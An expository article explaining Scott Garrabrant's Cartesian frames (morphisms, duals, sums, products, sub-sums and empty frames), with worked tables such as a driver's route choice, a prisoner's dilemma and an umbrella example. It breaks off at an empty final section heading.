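# Sums and Products of Cartesian Frames

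## Cartesian frames, the maps between them, and their duals

A Cartesian frame is a table that mathematically describes a situation in which an agent has a choice. Each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a way the environment might be, and each cell holds the world that results from that row and column. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in October 2020 in a series of twelve posts. The second post, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), defines two ways to combine a pair of frames into one: the sum, in which the agent chooses which of the two frames they are in, and the product, in which the environment chooses. Both depend on maps from one frame to another and on swapping a table's rows and columns.

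### One set of worlds, many boundaries

In the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant objects that the usual models of agency assume too much. They take as given an agent, an environment, and a stable channel of inputs and outputs between them, and they fix one way of dividing the world into variables. A clear example is Marcus Hutter's cybernetic agent model, in which an agent and an environment take turns exchanging actions and percepts. In the slides of an October 2020 talk, Garrabrant lists this model among the framework's "conceptual parents", along with game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality.

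A fixed boundary between an agent and its environment is a problem because people can often draw it in several places. When someone speaks, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. In *Cartesian Frames*, which presents part of the framework to philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) point out that one can describe a whole firm, its sales department, or a personal assistant inside that department as the agent. Each description puts different things on the agent's side of the boundary.

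Garrabrant proposes starting from a set W of possible worlds, typically complete histories, with no agent marked out in it. A Cartesian frame over W adds a first-person perspective. It is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of possible environments, and · is a function that takes an option a and an environment e to a world a · e in W. The same W can have many frames.

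The 2021 paper has a convenient example. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The seaside road is slow in rain and has a good view only in sun. The highway is always the same. The "worlds" here are just numbers for how much she likes the outcome:

| C | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

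A Cartesian frame looks like the payoff table of a game in normal form, except that its cells usually hold worlds instead of payoffs. A frame has no probabilities and doesn't specify which row the agent should pick. Garrabrant wanted a calculus of what an agent could do, to which someone might later add preferences. A row can also be a series of actions, such as "push the button every day for five years".

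### Morphisms

To compare two frames over the same W, say C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), Garrabrant uses morphisms. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps options of C to options of D, and h maps environments of D back to environments of C. For every option a of C and environment f of D, the cell (a, h(f)) in C's table must contain the same world as the cell (g(a), f) in D's table.

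Suppose now that the driver discovers a country road which is as fast as the highway and pleasant in any weather.

| D | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let g send each old road to the road of the same name, and let h do the same for the weather. The condition is then six equations, one for each of the two old roads in each of the three kinds of weather. For the seaside road they are 1 = 1, 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and for the highway all three are 5 = 5, so this is a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because such a morphism would have to send the country road to a row of C containing only 6s, and C's table has no 6.

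There are 9 possible functions g and 27 possible functions h here, and only two of the 243 pairs are morphisms. In the second, g sends both roads to the highway and h sends all weather to cloud. This pair satisfies the condition because the seaside road under cloud and the highway are both worth 5, and the table records nothing else. If the worlds also recorded which road she took, this pair would not be a morphism.

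Morphisms compose. If one leads from C to D and another from D to a third frame, then chaining the forward functions, and chaining the backward functions in reverse order, gives a morphism from C to the third frame. Every frame also has an identity morphism to itself. So the frames over W and their morphisms form a category (a collection of objects with composable arrows between them), called Chu(W).

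### An interface, or a comparison of strength

Garrabrant offers two interpretations of a morphism from C to D, and they pull in somewhat different directions.

On one interpretation, the morphism is an interface that lets C's agent play D's game. It defines a hybrid table with C's options as rows and D's environments as columns. The cell for option a and environment f contains a · h(f), which equals g(a) ⋆ f by the morphism condition. The table looks like C from the agent's side and like D from the environment's side, so the agent plays D's game, as Garrabrant puts it, "while still thinking that it is playing its own game". With the obvious morphism, the hybrid table is the driver's original one. With the odd morphism, every cell is 5. Whichever road the driver picks, she gets the value of the highway, and she can explain this by supposing that the sky is cloudy. An interface therefore keeps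 the two perspectives consistent, but it can still leave the agent with no influence over the outcome.

The other interpretation treats a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This is easiest to see when g and h are both injective. Then A is in effect a subset of B, and F a subset of E, so D's agent has all the old options, perhaps more, and faces no new environments. For any morphism, D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can, where a set S of worlds is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S. If row a of C lies inside S, then so does row g(a) of D, because each of its cells equals a · h(f) for some f, which is a cell of row a.

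The converse fails, so comparing ensurable sets is not enough to establish that a morphism exists. Consider a frame with rows (x y) and (y x), and another with the single row (x y). In both, the agent can ensure exactly those sets that contain x and y. Yet there is no morphism from the first to the second. Because the second frame has only one row, g must map both options to it, and the two options would then have to give the same world in some column of the first frame. They give different worlds in both columns. Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as a recipe for "strategy-stealing", by which D's agent can imitate every option of C's agent using a single translation of environments.

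A frame can be at least as strong as another without leaving its agent better off, because a column that D lacks might be one the agent would have welcomed. In a zero-sum game, where the environment works against the agent, fewer columns can only help, and Garrabrant uses that case to justify the word "stronger".

### When morphisms run both ways

Even with that caveat, the word covers both having more options and facing fewer possible environments. In Garrabrant's example, a student can study for a test or ignore it. If she ignores it, she gets a C+. If she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and whether the teacher is typical or demanding. Yesterday she could also have cheated for a sure A+, an option she has since ruled out, so yesterday's frame has an extra row. If instead she knew today that the teacher was demanding, her frame would have one fewer column. There is a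 morphism from her present frame to each of the other two, to the first because it adds an option and to the second because it removes an environment. There is no morphism in either direction between those two, because the informed student cannot guarantee an A+ and yesterday's student still had to allow for a typical teacher.

Here the two kinds of strength merely fail to line up. In a smaller example they collide:

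| C | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | x | x |
| a₁ | x | y |

Let D be the frame with one option b, one environment f and the single entry x, so neither the agent nor the environment has any choice. In C, the default outcome is x, but the agent and environment can reach y if they both cooperate, which Garrabrant calls a handshake.

Sending b to a₀ and both of C's environments to f gives a morphism from D to C, because every cell it compares is x. Sending both of C's options to b and f to e₀, whose column contains only x, gives a morphism from C to D. So by the criterion each agent is at least as strong as the other, although C's agent has two options and D's has only one.

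Garrabrant explains that one can get D from C in two ways. D is C plus a promise from the environment to play e₀, which makes D's agent stronger in the sense that less can interfere with it. D is also C plus a commitment by the agent to a₀, which makes C's agent stronger in the sense that it has more options. Either fact can give rise to a morphism. This is a real limit on the strength interpretation, and the result about ensurable sets shows why. In both frames the agent can ensure exactly the sets that contain x, so comparing what the agents can guarantee doesn't reveal the additional possibility in C, which neither the agent nor the environment can bring about alone.

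### How hard it is to find a morphism

In tables this small, one can find morphisms by inspection. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method and conjectured in 2020 that deciding whether a morphism exists might be NP-complete. A proposed morphism would then be quick to check, but finding one would be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems that hard. Garrabrant listed the question again in *Category-theory-first approaches*, the comments on the last post of the series, and said it "doesn't seem that important". No answer seems to have been published.

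The conjecture is true for finite frames, though, and has a short proof. The proof starts from three-colouring, a standard NP-complete problem in which one must decide whether each vertex of a graph can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. We turn the graph into two frames as follows.

- C has a column for each pair (v, c) of a vertex and a colour. One row, the name row, holds v in that column. Each edge also has a row, which holds c if v is an end of the edge and a blank otherwise.
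- D has a column for each vertex. Its name row holds v in column v. Each edge has six rows, one for each way to give its two ends different colours, with those colours at the ends and blanks elsewhere.

A morphism from C to D must send the name row to the name row, because no other row of D contains names. So h must send each vertex v to some pair (v, c), which assigns a colour to every vertex. Each edge's row in C must go to a row of D with those colours at the edge's two ends, and D has such a row only if the colours differ. Conversely, any valid colouring gives a morphism. So a morphism exists exactly when the graph has a three-colouring, and checking a proposed morphism takes one comparison for each pair of an option and an environment. The construction needs a separate world for each vertex, so W grows with the graph.

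In *Tukey morphisms between finite relations*, Barton, Coskey and Ellis (2023) studied a looser kind of map between tables of yes-or-no entries, with an implication in place of the equation. Their program classified all such tables with up to six rows and six columns. Raising the limit from five to six increased the running time from a few minutes to 30 hours, even with several lemmas as shortcuts. That time includes listing the tables, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to compare any single pair.

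### The dual

The dual of a frame C = (A, E, ·), written C\*, swaps the agent with the environment. Its options are E, its environments are A, and the cell for (e, a) holds a · e. In table form this is transposition. The driver's dual has three rows and two columns:

| C\* | seaside | highway |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 5 |
| cloud | 5 | 5 |
| sun | 7 | 5 |

Transposing twice restores the original table, so C\*\* = C. Transposing also reverses morphisms. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D\* to C\*, because the condition is the same equation with its two sides exchanged. The country road therefore strengthens the driver's position and weakens the weather's, since D\* has an extra column. By this symmetry, every theorem about options has a counterpart about environments. In particular, results about the sum become results about the product.

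It is less clear what the swap means. The rows of a frame are possible because the agent is free to choose among them. One can likewise read the columns as choices by the environment, or as the agent's uncertainty. Garrabrant finds the second view more interesting here. On that view, duality exchanges choice with uncertainty, so "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" If one adds probabilities, an agent's randomised strategy changes places with its probabilistic beliefs. Garrabrant concedes that this may be doing something weird, and the driver's dual illustrates the problem, since the weather does not decide anything. The algebra works on either view, and only translating it back into claims about agency needs care.

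### When two frames are the same

Two tables can differ in ways that make no difference to anyone's choices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a frame with rows (w₁ w₂ w₃) and (w₄ w₅ w₆) to this one:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| b₂ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
| b₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |

Options b₂ and b₃ lead to the same world in every environment, so the third row duplicates the second. Deleting it makes the two tables match. Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their tables match up to relabelling after we delete all duplicate rows and columns.

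How much this relation merges depends on how much detail the worlds contain. An agent that decides whether to go for a walk and, separately, whether to think about red or green has four options. Their four rows differ if the worlds include the agent's thoughts, but collapse to two if the worlds include only the walk and its consequences. Garrabrant likes the relation because it emphasizes differences between worlds and treats the lists of possible agents and environments as bookkeeping.

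Equivalent frames always have morphisms in both directions, but the converse fails, as the handshake example shows. Going from C to D and back sends a₁ to a₀, and these rows are not duplicates because they differ at e₁. Equivalence requires a round trip that returns every option and every environment as itself or as a duplicate. Barton and colleagues, who use looser maps, treat tables as equivalent whenever maps run both ways. For frames, that rule would make a situation with a possible handshake equivalent to one with no choices at all.

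### Where the mathematics comes from

Almost none of this algebra is new, and Garrabrant does not claim that it is. Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians and computer scientists had studied for decades, and their morphisms, duals, sums and products are the standard ones. Computer scientists had also connected Chu spaces to linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof can use up. In *The second calculus of binary relations* (1993), Vaughan Pratt started from the Chu space interpretation of linear logic and described Chu spaces as binary relations whose entries come from a set K of values, which for Garrabrant is W. The symbols ⊕ for the sum and & for the product come from linear logic.

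Garrabrant's contribution is to interpret the rows as what an agent could do, the columns as what it might face, and the standard operations as statements about who chooses what. This also changes which questions are worth asking. A Chu space theorist has no particular reason to care whether some row has all its entries in a set S, but in an account of agency, such a row means that the agent can guarantee an outcome in S.

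## The sum, in which the agent chooses the situation

The sum of two frames describes an agent who could be in either of two situations and gets to pick which. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. Their sum C ⊕ D is the frame (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄). Here A ⊔ B is the disjoint union, which contains every option of C and every option of D, and keeps two options separate even if they share a name. E × F is the set of all pairs (e, f) of an environment from C and an environment from D. The function ⋄ follows the rule

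- a ⋄ (e, f) = a · e if a is in A,
- a ⋄ (e, f) = a ⋆ f if a is in B.

An option from C therefore uses only the first half of the pair, and an option from D only the second half.

### Why the columns multiply

Take two frames with two options and two environments each:

| C | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₂ | w₃ |

| D | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | w₄ | w₅ |
| b₁ | w₆ | w₇ |

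In the slides of the October 2020 talk, Garrabrant labels each column of the sum with its pair of environments:

| C ⊕ D | e₀f₀ | e₀f₁ | e₁f₀ | e₁f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₂ | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| b₀ | w₄ | w₅ | w₄ | w₅ |
| b₁ | w₆ | w₇ | w₆ | w₇ |

The numbers of rows add because the agent ends up taking a single option from one of the two frames. The numbers of columns multiply because a column has to give a result for every row, so each column of the sum must specify what the environment does if the agent enters C and what it does if the agent enters D. Each column is therefore a policy, such as e₀f₁, which is "play e₀ if the agent picks C, and f₁ if the agent picks D".

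Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the sum with Rebecca, who has a chessboard in front of her. One frame describes her as a chess player considering which opening to use, and another describes her as a food-eater considering whether to put her plate on the board and have lunch. If she had tunnel vision, she might see only one of these frames. Their sum describes a Rebecca who can compare chess moves and also ask whether she wants to play chess at all. Her environment must be able to respond to any opening she plays and to her having lunch.

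Garrabrant also interprets the sum as a sequence in time. The agent first chooses which game to play. The environment then responds to that choice while the agent makes a move within the chosen game. So the environment knows which game it is in when it acts, but not the agent's move. The table shows this in column e₀f₁, where the environment plays e₀ against both a₀ and a₁.

If the environment could react to the exact option, it would have a separate response for each of the four rows, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 columns. That larger table is also the sum of four frames with one row each. Splitting an agent's options into smaller pieces before summing them therefore gives the environment more to react to, even though the agent's options stay the same.

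### The zero frame

Changing the order or grouping of the frames in a sum changes at most the labels on the rows and columns. The sum also has an identity, the zero frame 0, which has no options and exactly one environment, z. The options of C ⊕ 0 are A, since 0 contributes none, and its environments are the pairs (e, z), one for each e in E. Its table is therefore the same as C's except for the column labels.

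The lone environment matters. The null frame has no options either, but because it also has no environments, adding it to C would leave no pairs of environments and so remove every column of C.

The zero frame is also the initial object of Chu(W), which means that there is exactly one morphism from it to any frame D = (B, F, ⋆). Such a morphism consists of a function from the empty set to B and a function from F to {z}, and there is only one of each. The morphism condition has to hold for every option of 0, so it holds trivially because 0 has no options. If one reads a morphism as a comparison of strength, this means that every agent is at least as strong as an agent with no options.

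### The sum as a coproduct

The main theorem about the sum is that it is the coproduct of C and D in Chu(W). This means that there are morphisms from C and D into the sum, and that for any morphisms from C and D to an object K, there is exactly one morphism from the sum to K that agrees with them. Agreeing means that going from C to the sum and then to K is the same as going from C to K directly, and likewise for D.

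The inclusion of C into the sum is the pair (i, p), where i sends each option in A to itself in A ⊔ B and p sends (e, f) to e. The morphism condition requires a · p(e, f) = i(a) ⋄ (e, f), which holds because both sides equal a · e. The inclusion of D is the pair (j, q), where j sends each option in B to itself and q sends (e, f) to f.

Now let K = (M, N, •) be any frame with a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C and a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D. We need a morphism (g, h) from C ⊕ D to K, and can build it like this:

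- g(a) = g₀(a) if a is in A, and g(a) = g₁(a) if a is in B;
- h(n) = (h₀(n), h₁(n)) for every n in N.

For an option a in A, the rule for the sum gives a ⋄ h(n) = a · h₀(n). Because (g₀, h₀) is a morphism, this equals g₀(a) • n, which is g(a) • n. The same steps work for options in B, with h₁ and g₁. So (g, h) is a morphism, and it agrees with the two original morphisms by construction.

This morphism is also unique. Suppose (g′, h′) satisfies the same conditions. Composing the inclusion of C with (g′, h′) must give (g₀, h₀), so g′ equals g₀ on A, and the first component of h′(n) is h₀(n). Likewise, the inclusion of D requires that g′ equal g₁ on B and that the second component of h′(n) be h₁(n), which determines (g′, h′) completely.

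The proof needs every pair in E × F because different frames K can give different pairs (h₀(n), h₁(n)), and the codomain of h must contain all of them.

### The weakest agent stronger than both

Garrabrant explains the theorem by describing the agent of C ⊕ D as the weakest agent that is stronger than both C's agent and D's agent. The inclusions make it at least as strong as each. If K's agent is also at least as strong as both, then by the theorem there is a morphism from the sum to K, so K's agent is at least as strong as the sum's. Similarly, the larger of two numbers is the smallest number that is at least as large as both.

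The description "weakest agent stronger than both" is a little looser than the theorem, because two different frames can have morphisms in both directions. For example, adding 0 to the one-cell frame containing x gives the one-cell frame again. The handshake frame, with rows (x x) and (x y), has morphisms to and from the one-cell frame, so it fits the description equally well. But it isn't a coproduct, because uniqueness fails. The identity on the handshake frame and the round trip through the one-cell frame are different morphisms, and both agree with the inclusion of the one-cell frame. Uniqueness determines the sum's table up to relabelling.

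### Where the sum misleads

Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, the eighth post of the series, gives an example in which the sum has more environments than one would expect. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The worlds are Alice's payoffs, from 0 to 3:

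| Alice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 |

If Alice commits to cooperating, her frame is the single row (2 0). If she commits to defecting, it is (3 1). The real Alice can do either, so her frame ought to be the sum of these two. But the sum has four columns:

| Sum | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob reverses Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
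| cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the third column Bob makes the same choice as Alice, and in the fourth he makes the opposite choice. Bob can't follow either policy, because the players move without seeing each other's choice. Garrabrant calls these columns spurious environments.

They can affect what Alice should do. In both columns of her real frame, defecting earns her one more point than cooperating, which is the standard argument for defecting. That argument fails in the sum, because if Bob copies her, she gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

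According to Garrabrant, the sum would be correct for a modified game in which Bob can see Alice's choice. The columns are spurious only because of how we interpret the tables, and the definition of ⊕ uses only the tables. This fits the time-ordered reading, in which the environment always learns which frame the agent picked. When the two "games" are Alice's commitments, Bob learns her move by learning which game he is in.

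The theorem about coproducts still holds here, and it explains where the extra columns come from. Alice's real frame has morphisms from both commitments, so it must also have one from the sum. This morphism keeps her options as they are and sends each of Bob's two real moves to the column of the same name. There is no morphism back. It would have to send cooperating to cooperating, since no other row consists of 2s and 0s, and defecting to defecting for the same reason. The column in which Bob copies Alice, with a 2 above a 1, would then need a matching column in the real frame, which has none. So the real Alice is stronger than both committed Alices, but she isn't the weakest such agent, because the weakest one has to cope with every possible Bob, including those who react to her.

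Adding detail to the worlds wouldn't help. If each world recorded both players' moves, with Alice's first, the two committed frames would be (CC CD) and (DC DD). The sum would still pair each column of the first frame with each column of the second, including CC with DD, in which Bob copies Alice. This happens because the sum treats the two sets of columns as unrelated, so it doesn't record that "Bob cooperates" is the same move in both frames.

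Sometimes the sum gives the right answer anyway. The driver from the previous section can take the seaside road, with values (1 5 7) in rain, cloud and sun, or the highway, with values (5 5 5). Each of the sum's nine columns pairs a weather for the seaside road with a weather for the highway, but the second makes no difference because the highway's value is the same in all weather. Deleting the duplicates leaves three columns, which form the driver's original table. If rain slowed the highway as well, so that its row was (3 5 5), six distinct columns would remain. One of the three extra columns would have sun if she takes the seaside road and rain if she takes the highway. The extra columns are even harder to defend here by saying that the environment sees her choice, since the environment is the weather.

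The number of surplus columns grows quickly with the number of commitments. If Alice had ten options and Bob had ten moves, her real frame would have ten columns, and the sum of her ten commitments would have ten billion.

### Sub-sums

Garrabrant's repair is to allow some columns to go, but not too many. A sub-sum of C and D is a frame (A ⊔ B, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of E × F and ⋄ follows the same rule as in the sum. It must meet two conditions:

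- keeping only the rows in A gives a frame biextensionally equivalent to C;
- keeping only the rows in B gives a frame biextensionally equivalent to D.

In other words, after deleting columns, one must still be able to recover each original frame by crossing out the other frame's options and then any duplicates. Garrabrant writes C ⊞ D for the set of all sub-sums.

If C and D both have at least one environment, the full sum is itself a sub-sum. Crossing out D's rows leaves C's table with each column repeated once for every environment of D, and deleting the repeats gives C. If D has no environments and C has both options and environments, the sum has no columns, so C can't be recovered and there are no sub-sums.

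In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum has four columns, so there are 16 ways to choose which to keep. Each committed Alice has only one row, which makes the conditions easy to check. The top row must still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Each of these numbers appears in exactly two columns:

- 2 where Bob cooperates or copies,
- 0 where he defects or reverses,
- 3 where he cooperates or reverses,
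- 1 where he defects or copies.

A selection fails if it leaves out both of the columns for some number. Deleting one column can't cause this, deleting two causes it for four of the six possible pairs, and deleting three or four always causes it. So seven selections work: one that keeps all four columns, four that keep three, and two that keep two.

| Columns kept | Selections | Sub-sums |
|---|---|---|
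| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the sixteen selections qualify. One of the nine that fail keeps only the columns in which Bob cooperates and reverses, which gives rows (2 0) and (3 3). Defecting would then guarantee Alice a 3, but if she is committed to defecting, she could actually get a 1.

The seven sub-sums correspond to different assumptions about Bob. The full sum fits a Bob who sees Alice's choice and can respond however he likes. The sub-sum without the last column fits a Bob who might ignore her choice or copy it, but would never reverse it. Two sub-sums have only two columns. One is Alice's real frame, with rows (2 0) and (3 1). In the other, with rows (2 0) and (1 3), Bob always either copies Alice's choice or reverses it.

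So the repair gives a set of candidate frames, C ⊞ D, which includes the right one, but the modeller has to choose it. The set can be large. If Bob had three moves and each committed Alice got a different payoff from each move, 265 of the 512 possible selections would qualify.

No operation that treats equivalent frames alike can return the right sub-sum automatically. The order of a frame's columns has no meaning, so (3 1) and (1 3) are the same frame up to relabelling. But lining up the columns of (2 0) with those of (3 1) gives Alice's real frame, while lining them up with those of (1 3) gives the frame in which Bob always reacts, and these two results are not equivalent. Garrabrant proves that replacing C and D with equivalent frames leaves their sub-sums the same up to equivalence. This is possible because the set C ⊞ D contains both results. To choose between them, the modeller has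 to know which columns of the two frames describe the same move by Bob, which neither frame specifies.

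## The product, in which the environment chooses the situation

In the product, the agent could again be in either of two situations, but the environment picks which one. For frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) over the same W, the product C & D is the frame (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄), where

- (a, b) ⋄ e = a · e if e is in E,
- (a, b) ⋄ e = b ⋆ e if e is in F.

An option is now a pair of plans, one for each situation, while an environment comes from only one of the two frames. The same 2 × 2 frames that illustrated the sum, with worlds w₀ to w₃ in C and w₄ to w₇ in D, have this product:

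| C & D | e₀ | e₁ | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀b₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₄ | w₅ |
| a₀b₁ | w₀ | w₁ | w₆ | w₇ |
| a₁b₀ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
| a₁b₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₆ | w₇ |

The product has one row for each pair of rows from C and D, and its columns are those of C plus those of D. Option a₀b₁ means "play a₀ if this is C, and b₁ if this is D", and only the half for the frame the environment chooses affects the outcome.

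In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant also interprets the product as a sequence in time. The environment chooses a frame, the agent observes the choice, and then both move at the same time within that frame. The agent doesn't see the environment's move within the frame, which is why row a₀b₁ pairs a₀ with both e₀ and e₁.

A later post, *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), describes a mining robot, a drilling robot, and an AI supervisor that can override one of the robots. In the sum, the supervisor decides which robot to take over. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator, decides, and the supervisor then selects that robot's action. The other robot runs by itself in both cases.

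### An agent who knows the weather

Suppose that an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella (u) or not (n). If it is certainly raining, her frame has a single column with the worlds ur and nr. If it is certainly sunny, the column has us and ns. The product of these two frames is

| Rain & Sun | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| uu: always carry | ur | us |
| nn: never carry | nr | ns |
| un: carry only in rain | ur | ns |
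| nu: carry only in sun | nr | us |

Garrabrant had already used this table in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* to describe an agent who sees the weather before deciding. An agent who can't see it has only the first two rows. The other two rows, in which the agent reacts to the weather, come from pairing the plans. Neither original frame contains such an option, because each has only one kind of weather.

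The table is the same whichever options we treat as basic. We can start from uu and nn and build the other two as policies, or we can start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build "always carry" by following the first when it rains and the second when it is sunny. Garrabrant doesn't want to privilege either description.

If she has to decide before looking outside, the product gives her two options she doesn't have. This is the prisoner's dilemma problem with the roles reversed. If we transpose the sum of Alice's two commitments and write ur for 2, us for 3, nr for 0 and ns for 1, we get the umbrella table. Bob's copying becomes "carry only in rain", and his reversing becomes "carry only in sun".

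The same repair works for products, where a modeller can delete rows as long as each original frame can still be recovered, up to duplicates, from its own columns. Seven of the sixteen possible selections of rows qualify here, as seven selections of columns did for Alice. One keeps only uu and nn, describing the agent who can't see the weather.

### Duality between the sum and the product

What worked for this one pair of tables works in general. The sum and the product are the same operation seen from opposite sides:

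- C & D = (C\* ⊕ D\*)\*,
- C ⊕ D = (C\* & D\*)\*.

To check the first identity on the umbrella frames, transpose each of them into a single row, (ur nr) for rain and (us ns) for sun, and take the sum:

| Rain\* ⊕ Sun\* | uu | un | nu | nn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | ur | ur | nr | nr |
| s | us | ns | us | ns |

Transposing this table gives the four rows of Rain & Sun in a different order. For arbitrary frames, C\* ⊕ D\* has options E ⊔ F and environments A × B, and e paired with (a, b) gives a · e or b ⋆ e, depending on which frame e comes from. Swapping options and environments gives the definition of the product. To get the second identity, apply the first to C\* and D\* and take the dual of both sides.

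These identities have the form of De Morgan's laws in logic, with the dual in place of "not". One of those laws is that "P and Q" is equivalent to "not (not-P or not-Q)".

### The product theorem

The sum of C and D is their coproduct in Chu(W), so by duality C & D is their categorical product. This means that there are morphisms from C & D to C and to D, and that for any frame K with morphisms to C and D, exactly one morphism from K to C & D gives those morphisms when composed with the ones from C & D.

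Let K = (M, N, •) have a morphism (g₀, h₀) to C and a morphism (g₁, h₁) to D. Taking duals reverses both, so (h₀, g₀) goes from C\* to K\* and (h₁, g₁) from D\* to K\*. By the coproduct theorem, exactly one morphism from C\* ⊕ D\* to K\* agrees with these two. Taking duals again gives exactly one morphism from K to (C\* ⊕ D\*)\*, which is C & D. Written out, it is the pair (g, h) with

- g(m) = (g₀(m), g₁(m)) for every m in M;
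- h(e) = h₀(e) if e is in E, and h(e) = h₁(e) if e is in F.

The morphism from C & D to C sends (a, b) to a and each environment e of C to the same e in the product. The one to D works the same way.

Garrabrant describes the agent of C & D as the strongest agent that is weaker than both C's agent and D's. In the weather example, the product's agent is weaker than the agent in the rain frame because she faces more environments, even though she knows the weather and has four options to the other's two. The agent in the rain frame can guarantee the single world ur, while the product's agent has to allow for sun.

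The agent who can't see the weather illustrates what "strongest" means here. Her frame has morphisms to both the rain frame and the sun frame, so she is also weaker than both of their agents. By the theorem, her frame therefore has a morphism to the product, which sends "carry" to uu and "don't carry" to nn. There is no morphism back, because it would have to send un, whose worlds are ur and ns, to (ur us) or (nr ns), and each of these contains a world other than those two.

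Like its counterpart for the sum, this description is a little looser than the theorem.

### Frames with no cells

The top frame ⊤ has one option, t, and no environments. It is the dual of the zero frame, which has one environment and no options. The null frame has neither options nor environments and is its own dual. Every table without cells reduces to one of these three, because empty rows are all duplicates of each other, and so are empty columns.

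⊤ is the identity of the product, since the options of C & ⊤ are the pairs (a, t), one for each a in A, and its environments are those of C. ⊤ is also the terminal object of Chu(W), which means that every frame has exactly one morphism to it. This follows by duality, since 0 is initial. It also follows directly, because there is only one function from A to {t} and only one from the empty set to E, and the morphism condition holds vacuously.

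The slides of Garrabrant's October 2020 talk mistakenly call ⊤ the initial object. A morphism from ⊤ to D would need a function from F, the set of D's environments, to the empty set, and no such function exists unless F is empty.

Combining two different empty frames gives these results:

| Frames | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and null | null | 0 |
| 0 and ⊤ | ⊤ | 0 |
| null and ⊤ | ⊤ | null |

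For example, 0 ⊕ ⊤ has the option t. Each of its environments would pair an environment of 0 with one of ⊤, but ⊤ has no environments, so the sum has none either and is ⊤. The options of 0 & ⊤ would also be pairs, and there are none because 0 has no options. One environment remains, so the product is 0. There are morphisms from 0 to null and from null to ⊤ but none in the other direction, so the sum of two empty frames is always the stronger of the two and the product is the weaker.

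For any frame C, the sum C ⊕ ⊤ is equivalent to ⊤, because it has at least one option and no environments. Likewise, the product C & 0 is equivalent to 0, because it has at least one environment and no options.

The agent of ⊤ is the strongest of all, even though it has only one option. An agent ensures S if it has a row with no entry outside S, and the agent of ⊤ has an empty row. It therefore ensures S, the complement of S, and even the empty set of worlds. I wouldn't call that omnipotence, since no world ever results.

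A better interpretation is that ⊤ describes a situation that can't arise. If someone promises the umbrella agent both that it is raining and that it is sunny, no column of her table satisfies both promises, and a table with no columns is equivalent to ⊤. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* reaches the same frame another way. The tensor C ⊗ D describes one agent who makes the choices of both C's agent and D's agent. If both are the same person, the combined agent could choose to carry the umbrella as C's agent and leave it at home as D's agent. No environment is compatible with that pair of choices, and a column needs an entry for every row, so the tensor has no columns.

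On this interpretation, C & ⊤ is equivalent to C because the environment can't choose the impossible situation. C ⊕ ⊤ is harder to make sense of. The sum requires the environment to have a response ready in case the agent picks the impossible situation, even though one might expect her to ignore it, and no such response exists.

Garrabrant's first post extends the umbrella example with a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Garrabrant models this by adding a column with the same world, m, in every row. This is the product with a one-cell frame containing m, in which the unborn agent has one option that makes no difference. The product with 0 would be the wrong model, even though the meteor situation has no agent, because it would leave her with no options in rain or sun either. Each of her options in a product must include a plan for every situation, and 0 has no plans to include.

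Adding null to a frame can produce an agent that ensures sets neither original agent could. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of a frame C whose only cell contains w. C's agent can ensure only the sets that contain w, and null's agent can ensure nothing. But C ⊕ null has an option and no environments, so its agent can ensure every set. Garrabrant suggests treating null as "not a real Cartesian frame". That is reasonable for interpretation, but we still need null in the algebra because ⊤ & null equals null. Adding ⊤ also removes all the environments, but this is less surprising because ⊤'s agent could already ensure every set.

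### Duplicates do no harm

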